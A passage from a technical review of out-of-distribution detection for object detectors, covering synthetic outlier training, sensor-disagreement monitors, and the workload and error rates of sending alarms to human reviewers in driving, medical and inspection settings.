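The first section explained how training turns unlabelled objects into examples of background. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, reverse this by adding unusual objects to the training images and labelling them as a new class, "unknown". They call the method SynOE-OD and prepare the training data as follows:

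1. They ask ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street, which gives a list of 90 items, such as penguins, sofas and crates.
2. An image generator paints these objects into real street scenes, either in place of a known object or on an empty part of the road.
3. Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, checks each result. It draws a tighter box if the object is there. If the generator has painted another car instead of a penguin, the researchers restore the original car and its label. If Grounding DINO finds nothing, they remove the box.
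4. They fine-tune a detector on these images with the extra class.

Without the tighter boxes, average precision for unknown objects fell from 46.9% to 1.3% on RoadObstacle, a set of real road scenes with obstacles.

The finished detector can report unknown objects directly and needs no separate monitor. The next table shows its results on the 557 obstacles in RoadObstacle. The ordinary detector was trained only on known classes, and every box it drew counted as "unknown", whatever class the detector gave it.

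| Detector | Obstacles found | Recall | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 16 | 2.9% | 17 |
| Ordinary detector | 142 | 25.5% | 144 |
| SynOE-OD | 474 | 85.2% | 471 |

The ordinary detector's boxes covered only 25.5% of the obstacles, so no method of scoring those boxes could have found more. SynOE-OD found more than three times as many, but half of its "unknown" boxes were wrong. A car that braked for every "unknown" box would often stop for obstacles that aren't there.

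The results were less clear on RoadAnomaly, a set of web images that includes flocks of sheep and other crowded groups. SynOE-OD found 57.3% of the unknown objects and the ordinary detector found 60.9%, but the ordinary detector made 6,772 false detections, compared with 1,222 for SynOE-OD.

A larger network trained on additional street scenes raised average precision on RoadObstacle to 57.6%. Grounding DINO reached 48.5% with a set of prompts and no training on synthetic objects, so an open-vocabulary detector is a serious alternative if the vehicle has enough computing power to run it.

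The detector can find kinds of obstacles that it never saw labelled as unknown. Ilyas and colleagues retrained it after removing, from the list of 90 items, the 20 that also occur in the test images. Average precision on RoadObstacle fell only from 48.7% to 47.2%, compared with 48.3% when they removed 20 unrelated items instead.

Leaving those 20 kinds of object in the training images but removing their labels lowered average precision on RoadAnomaly from 26.0% to 20.0%. Omitting the objects entirely had lowered it only to 25.8%, so nearly all of the loss came from training the detector to treat them as background.

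#### The effect on known classes

Adding the new class lowered mAP on the known classes from 40.8% to 38.8%. Average precision fell by 3.5 points for bicycles, 3.2 for trailers, 2.4 for motorcycles, 0.9 for pedestrians and 0.7 for buses. Much of this drop seems avoidable. The generator had painted over 838 of the 2,285 bicycles in the training images but no pedestrians or buses, so the detector had fewer bicycles to learn from.

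Using fewer synthetic objects also helps. Using a quarter of the altered images lowered average precision on RoadObstacle from 48.7% to 46.4%, and mAP on known classes was only 0.4 points below that of an ordinary detector.

Training for longer involves a similar compromise. Between the first and fourth passes through the training data, mAP on known classes rose from about 34% to 41%, while average precision on LostAndFound, another set of road obstacles, fell from 36.1% to 27.5%. Engineers who stop training when mAP on known classes is highest could lose some of the ability to detect unknown objects that they wanted to add.

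These averages don't show what happens to the bicycles that the detector no longer recognizes. If it reports some of them as unknown objects, the car can still avoid them, but if it ignores them, it finds some additional obstacles while missing cyclists. A test of the method should count these two outcomes separately.

### Using a second sensor or earlier frames

*TRIM* also mentions monitors that look for disagreements between sensors. If LiDAR measures a solid object in the lane and the camera detector has no box there, the car can treat that spot as an obstacle without identifying the object. This works for both the missed pedestrian and the ignored deer. *TRIM* notes that adding a sensor only for monitoring is not always worth the cost, but many automated vehicles already carry LiDAR or radar.

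The monitor should compare the camera detector's boxes with the raw LiDAR points, or with the output of a detector for obstacles of any class. A LiDAR detector trained on cars, pedestrians and cyclists may have learned to ignore a deer. If the camera detector misses the deer too, comparing the two detectors won't reveal the error. Even a comparison with raw points may miss a distant or very flat object, because few points come from it.

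Earlier frames can also reveal a miss. Dario and colleagues describe an existing monitor that checks whether objects suddenly disappear from the detector's output. If the detector has tracked a cyclist for two seconds and then loses him in the middle of an empty road, he is probably still there. The check cannot catch an object that the detector has never found.

### When unfamiliarity predicts a miss

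Whether an OOD score for the whole image can warn of a miss depends on why the detector misses things.

Detecting out-of-distribution inputs can help catch missed objects when the style or viewpoint is unusual. In Zimmermann and colleagues' tests, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 54.3% for predicting misses on ordinary photographs but averaged 68.9% across the COCO-O styles. Miller and colleagues found that unusual viewpoints also caused more misses. Faster R-CNN missed 37.5% of the objects that a person had rotated in front of a robot, compared with 28.8% on COCO.

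But not every unusual condition has this effect. On a set of photographs taken in low light, the same detector missed 28.4% of objects, almost the same share as on COCO. The sets contain different classes, so this doesn't prove that darkness is harmless, but rejecting every dark photograph would have done little to lower the detector's miss rate.

Detectors also miss familiar objects that are occluded or far away, and such misses are common in any set of street scenes. In the 1000 × 600 street photograph, a distant pedestrian 12 pixels wide and 30 high covers less than two of the 2,400 cells in the feature grid. If a monitor averages the features over the image, he contributes less than 0.1% of the average and hardly changes the score.

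The same calculation applies to LFA, which also averages over the image. It probably learns that detectors often miss someone in a street with many parked cars, rather than recognizing the missed pedestrian. This can be a useful warning, but it will also cause alarms in many similar streets where the detector has missed nobody. In *TRIM*, a nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 61.7%, compared with 67.9% for a trained monitor that used the same summaries of a single frame. Unfamiliarity was therefore somewhat informative there, but training on examples of actual misses worked better.

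Although the deer really is unfamiliar, a whole-image score can miss it as easily as the distant pedestrian if it fills only a few cells. A detector with an "unknown" class checks each part of the image separately, so it suits this task better. Distance is still a problem, though. The larger SynOE-OD network's average precision on RoadObstacle was 90.2% for large obstacles and 47.4% for small ones.

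## Sending uncertain cases to a person

When a monitor raises an alarm, the system can send the decision to a person. How much that person can do depends mainly on the time available.

A driver or remote operator has to act within seconds, so an alarm about a single object usually comes too late. At 50 km/h, a car travels 35 metres in 2.5 seconds, so it should start braking for a deer 30 metres ahead without waiting for a person to respond. Predicting misses early doesn't solve this. *TRIM* achieved an AUROC of only 66.8% for misses 2.5 seconds ahead, and catching 95% of them meant flagging 87% of the other frames. Alarms are most useful to a driver when the OOD condition lasts, as with fog or mud on the lens, because the driver can take over until it clears.

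A reviewer who checks an image before anyone acts on it has more time. A suspicious bag can wait beside the X-ray machine, and a medical scan can wait for a doctor. The reviewer can check individual objects, including unknown objects that the detector reported as known ones. They need to see the whole image, because a cut-out of the flagged box would leave out anything the detector missed.

An annotator labels flagged images for retraining, perhaps weeks later. This is too late to prevent the original error, but a false alarm wastes only a little of the annotator's time. Corner cases such as the concrete mixer are useful for retraining even if the detector got them right, and so are ignored unknowns such as the deer. The flagged images should be varied, because training on a hundred frames of the same mixer improves the detector little more than training on one.

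### How many alarms a person would receive

*TRIM*'s test set has 6,019 LiDAR frames recorded at two per second, which is about 50 minutes of driving. Of the frames, 918 contain a missed object and 5,101 do not. At 95% recall, the monitor flags 872 frames with a miss (0.95 × 918) and 3,872 without one (0.759 × 5,101). The table repeats the calculation for lower recalls.

| Recall | Frames with a miss flagged | Failure-free frames flagged | Share of all frames flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
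|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 459 | 1,219 | 28% | 27% |
| 80% | 734 | 2,561 | 55% | 22% |
| 90% | 826 | 3,275 | 68% | 20% |
| 95% | 872 | 3,872 | 79% | 18% |

About 15% of all frames contain a miss, and at 95% recall a frame that raises an alarm is only slightly more likely to contain one than a frame picked at random. Even at 50% recall there are 33 alarms a minute, far too many for a driver. If a reviewer took ten seconds per frame, checking the alarms from these 50 minutes would take 4.7 hours at 50% recall and 13 hours at 95%.

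For single boxes, the result depends on how common unknown objects are. Suppose a detector reports 10,000 boxes and 1% of them cover unknown objects. PLUM's FPR95 on BDD100K and COCO was 24.35%, so a threshold that keeps 95% of the ID boxes would flag about 76 of the 100 OOD boxes and 495 of the 9,900 ID boxes.

| Share of boxes that are OOD | OOD boxes flagged | ID boxes flagged | Share of flags that are right |
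|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 of 10 | 500 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 76 of 100 | 495 | 13% |
| 5% | 378 of 500 | 475 | 44% |
| 10% | 757 of 1,000 | 450 | 63% |

The 1% share of OOD boxes is an assumption. The share in the benchmark is close to this, but it depends on how many images the benchmark takes from each dataset, so it doesn't estimate the share on a real road. At least half of the flags are correct only if more than 6.2% of the boxes are OOD.

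The reviewer's workload barely falls when unknown objects become rarer, because nearly all the flags come from the fixed 5% of ID boxes. A street with no unknown objects would still produce 500 flags. A threshold that keeps 99% or 99.9% of ID boxes would reduce the workload, but FPR95 doesn't measure how many unknown objects the monitor would still catch at that setting. Anyone planning to send alarms to people should measure that directly.

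### Grouping alarms over time

Counting boxes overstates the number of decisions a person has to make, because the same object appears in many frames. At ten frames per second with ten boxes in each, a detector reports 10,000 boxes in 100 seconds. If every object stays in view for five seconds, these boxes cover 200 objects, and two of them are unknown at the assumed 1%. A tracker, which links the boxes of one object across frames, can combine the flags into one alarm per object.

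The rule for combining the flags strongly affects how often known objects trigger alarms. Suppose that the flags in different frames are independent. If the system raises an alarm for every object with at least one flagged box, it does so for 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92% of the known objects. If it instead requires flags on at least three of the first five boxes, it raises an alarm for 0.1% of the known objects and 90% of the unknown ones.

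Real flags, like the detector's errors, are rarely independent between frames. At the opposite extreme, the monitor flags either all of an object's boxes or none of them. The three-of-five rule then raises an alarm for 5% of the known objects and 76% of the unknown ones:

| Flags on the same object | Alarms for the 198 known objects | Alarms for the 2 unknown objects |
|---|---|---|
| Independent between frames | 0.2 | 1.8 |
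| Identical in every frame | 9.9 | 1.5 |

Either way, grouping reduces the 571 flagged boxes to a number of alarms that a reviewer can manage. But if the flags are identical in every frame, only 13% of the alarms are correct, the same as before grouping. Lee and colleagues suggest accumulating evidence over video frames as a next step but did not test it.

Grouping would help less with *TRIM*. If the detector misses a pedestrian for three seconds, one alarm is enough for all six frames. But at 95% recall the monitor flags 79% of frames, so merging neighbouring alarms would produce an almost continuous alarm.

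### Choosing a threshold from costs and capacity

*TRIM* recommends choosing the threshold by the relative cost of missed errors and false alarms. Let C_m be the cost of a miss that nobody reviews, C_r the cost of one review, and q the probability that a given frame contains a miss. If the reviewer always notices the miss and can still prevent the harm, a review is worthwhile when

q × C_m > C_r, or q > C_r / C_m

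A person should review a frame if its chance of containing a miss is at least C_r / C_m, where C_r is the cost of a review and C_m is the cost of a miss. If a miss costs as much as ten reviews, for example, this threshold is 10%. If reviewers notice only a share h of the misses, the threshold rises to C_r / (h × C_m), because each review catches fewer misses on average.

A monitor's score is often a poor estimate of q, so it is safer to work from counts on labelled frames. The next table uses the counts above to show how many extra reviews each increase in *TRIM*'s recall requires:

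| Change in recall | Extra reviews | Extra misses caught | Reviews per extra miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviews to 50% | 1,678 | 459 | 3.7 |
| 50% to 80% | 1,617 | 275 | 5.9 |
| 80% to 90% | 806 | 92 | 8.8 |
| 90% to 95% | 643 | 46 | 14 |
| 95% to reviewing every frame | 1,275 | 46 | 28 |

If a miss is as bad as ten extra reviews, 90% recall is the best of these options, since going further takes 14 more reviews for each miss avoided. If a miss is worse than 28 extra reviews, reviewing every frame is better than stopping at 95%. Missing a pedestrian is surely worse than that, so this monitor is a poor way to decide which frames a safety reviewer can skip. It could still help an annotator, who loses only one training example with each miss.

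The reviewer's capacity may require a stricter threshold than the cost rule. If a system reports 10,000 boxes a day and the reviewer can check 200, the monitor can send only the most suspicious 2%. The cost rule still shows how many of the other boxes would be worth paying a second reviewer to check.

Reviewers need spare capacity for clusters of false alarms, like those from a row of parked cars in low sun. If the average number of alarms equals the reviewers' capacity, the backlog from such a cluster may take a very long time to clear. The specification should also state what happens to a case that nobody has time to check. An airport can hold a bag until someone checks it, but a moving car needs an automatic response, such as slowing down.

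### Learning the threshold from the reviewer's answers

Each answer from a reviewer is also a labelled example from the place where the system is in use. Engineers have few such examples of OOD inputs beforehand, so they usually set the threshold on ID data alone. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, use the answers to adjust the threshold while an image classifier is running. They want at most 5% of OOD images to pass as ID, with as few reviews as possible:

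1. At first, the system sends every image to an expert, who says whether it is ID or OOD.
2. Once it has a usable threshold, it sends every image that scores below the threshold, plus a random 20% of those above.
3. From the answers, it estimates the share of OOD images that would pass at each possible threshold. An OOD image found in the random 20% counts five times, because it stands for five such images.
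4. It adds a safety margin to each estimate and picks the lowest threshold at which the total is at most 5%.

The margin explains why the first step takes so long. After N confirmed OOD images, and while the expert is still reviewing everything, the margin in their experiments is

0.5 × √((ln ln(0.75N) + ln 5) / N)

This falls to 5% at about N = 330, so no threshold can qualify before then, however good the score is. Their simulations agree with this closely. The last column multiplies the first two:

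| Share of images that are OOD | Images reviewed before the first usable threshold | OOD images among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 |

If only 1% of images were OOD, the expert would have to review about 35,000 before the system could accept any by itself. At ten seconds each, that is almost 100 hours of work.

The expert's workload can stay high afterwards. In the simulation, ID scores average 5.5 and OOD scores average −6, both with a standard deviation of 4. The lowest threshold that lets at most 5% of OOD images pass is 0.58, and 11% of ID images score below it. If 20% of images are OOD, the expert must still review 42% of all images, and about a third of these reviews are random checks. Fewer random checks would save work, but the system would take longer to detect a new kind of OOD image.

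The guarantee assumes that the OOD images keep coming from the same distribution. It still holds if they become more or less common, but a new kind of OOD image can make the old threshold unsafe. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore test a version that uses only the most recent confirmed OOD images, and one that goes back to full review when it detects a change. Their experiments use a narrower margin than the one in their proof, tuned by simulation, so the results support the method but aren't covered by the formal guarantee.

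If the system selects only the detector's boxes for review, even the random checks never show the reviewer a deer that the detector ignored, so the estimate of how many unknown objects pass leaves it out. Finding it would require random checks of whole images.

### Using the answers to improve the score

No threshold can help much if the score ranks many OOD images above ID ones. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) therefore also uses the confirmed OOD images to train a new score, which a small network computes from the classifier's features. Starting from the energy score, this increased the share of ID images accepted without review by over 40% compared with adjusting only the threshold. Both methods accepted fewer than 5% of OOD images.

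The gain from a score that keeps changing comes later, because such a score needs a wider margin. In the experiments the margin was 30% wider. Since it shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of confirmed OOD images, the system needs about 70% more of these images before it can accept anything. When the kind of OOD image changed, more OOD images passed at first than with a fixed score, because the updated score had specialized in the old kind.

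#### Feedback on an object detector's boxes

Caldarella and colleagues tested human feedback on object detectors. The annotator only confirms or corrects the monitor's decision about whether a box covers a known class, and doesn't have to draw boxes or name classes. A small network learns from these answers using the detector's features, while the detector itself stays unchanged. Training pulls the features of known objects together and pushes those of unknown objects away from them. The system also retrains on features saved from earlier sessions so that it doesn't forget older kinds of unknown object.

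For a detector trained on PASCAL-VOC and used on COCO images, the network started with examples of 30 unknown classes and then received four rounds of feedback, each with six new classes. The test used six other classes that appeared in none of the rounds. The table gives FPR95 on unseen classes for this detector and for one trained on COCO and used on OpenImages. The comparison method is an ordinary classifier trained on the same answers.

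| Detector's training data and test images | Method | Before feedback | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC and COCO | Caldarella and colleagues | 40.4% | 25.0% |
| PASCAL-VOC and COCO | Ordinary classifier | 37.5% | 35.6% |
| COCO and OpenImages | Caldarella and colleagues | 65.6% | 41.5% |
| COCO and OpenImages | Ordinary classifier | 64.9% | 50.2% |

This is good evidence that answers about some unknown objects help with others, and that how the network learns from those answers matters. Updating the network takes about ten seconds for a few thousand examples on an ordinary graphics card.

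A lower FPR95 doesn't automatically reduce the reviewer's work. In the example with 10,000 boxes and 1% unknown objects, lowering FPR95 from 40% to 25% means that the monitor catches 75 unknown boxes instead of 60. It still flags 495 known ones, because the threshold is set to accept 95% of known objects. To reduce the number of reviews, the team has to choose a threshold that accepts more known objects, and the monitor will then catch fewer than 75 of the unknown ones.

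#### Asking about only a few cases

A busy hospital can't realistically review everything at the start. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) limits physicians to reviewing 5% of the images. Its system classifies medical images, such as photographs of skin conditions, and has to recognize diseases outside its list. It divides the scores seen so far into a low and a high group, and asks physicians about images just above the dividing line. It chooses these because it would only just accept them, and wrongly accepting an unknown disease is the most dangerous mistake.

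The system stores the features of every image a physician has reviewed, and corrects the score s of each later image:

corrected score = s + 0.08 × (S_ID − S_OOD + H)

S_ID and S_OOD are the image's similarities to the closest confirmed ID and OOD images. If the larger similarity is at least 0.8, H is +1 when the closest image is ID and −1 when it is OOD. Otherwise, H is zero. An image with a similarity of 0.9 to a confirmed OOD image and 0.6 to a confirmed ID image therefore loses 0.08 × 1.3 = 0.104 points.

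Physicians' answers reduced average FPR95 across four sets of medical images from 72.6% to 60.3% and raised average AUROC from 75.5% to 81.9%. When the system's own guesses replaced those answers, FPR95 was 70.4%, so the improvement depended largely on correct answers.

Choosing the images carefully matters much less. With random images and the same correction, FPR95 was 62.5%, about two points worse than with careful selection, and random selection did better on one of the four sets. A hospital could therefore start with random reviews, which also give an unbiased estimate of how often the system is wrong.

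The improvement varied widely between datasets. FPR95 fell from 51.3% to 22.4% on NCT-CRC but only from 78.1% to 77.2% on BreakHis, though both are sets of tissue images. Even with physicians reviewing 5% of the images, the system would miss more than half of the images of unknown diseases on average, so it is not safe to let it process the other 95% unsupervised.

### When reviewers make mistakes

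All these studies use dataset labels as the reviewer's answers, so they measure the value of perfect answers. They do not report how often real reviewers are wrong or how they respond when most alarms are false. The survey by Schotschneider and colleagues describes a monitor that asks people for labels, but it monitors an image classifier, and the survey gives no figures on the reviewers' workload. A team that wants to send a detector's alarms to people therefore cannot estimate its error rate from this work and should run a trial.

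*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), a study of factory inspection, warns that real reviewers get tired, disagree about ambiguous cases and change their standards over time. Its system stores features of small patches of normal products and flags whatever differs from them. If a reviewer wrongly calls a defective product normal, up to 784 patches showing the defect can enter this store. That is about 6.5% of a full store of 12,000 patches, but ten times the size of a new store, which holds 78. Mistakes therefore do the most damage at the start, when reviewers also have the least experience with the system.

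Expert errors could also make the threshold method of Vishwakarma and colleagues ineffective when OOD images are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 images are OOD and the expert gives a wrong answer 1% of the time. The expert correctly labels 99 OOD images but also labels 99 ID images as OOD. A threshold that actually lets through 5% of OOD images and 90% of ID images would then appear to let through about 47% of the images labeled OOD. To bring this estimate below 5%, the system would have to reject at least 90% of ID images, so nearly all images would still go to the expert.

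The opposite error, in which the expert overlooks an OOD image, is more dangerous because it can make an unsafe threshold look safe. Suppose 10% of OOD images pass the monitor, and the expert overlooks half of those in the random checks, perhaps because they closely resemble a known class. The estimate is then only about 5%. Yamada and colleagues suggest that methods for learning from noisy labels could correct these mistakes, but they leave this to future work.

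Frequent false alarms could make reviewers more likely to overlook unknown objects. With PLUM and 1% unknown objects, 87% of the flags are false, and a reviewer may start to dismiss flags too quickly. If the reviewer dismissed one in five of the correct flags, the number of unknown boxes caught would fall from 76 to about 61 in 100, as if the monitor's FPR95 had risen from 24% to 39%. Engineers can measure how often reviewers dismiss correct flags by mixing cases with known answers into the queue. They can also add a "not sure" button, so that a tired reviewer doesn't have to guess, which sends the case to a second reviewer and leaves the monitor unchanged.
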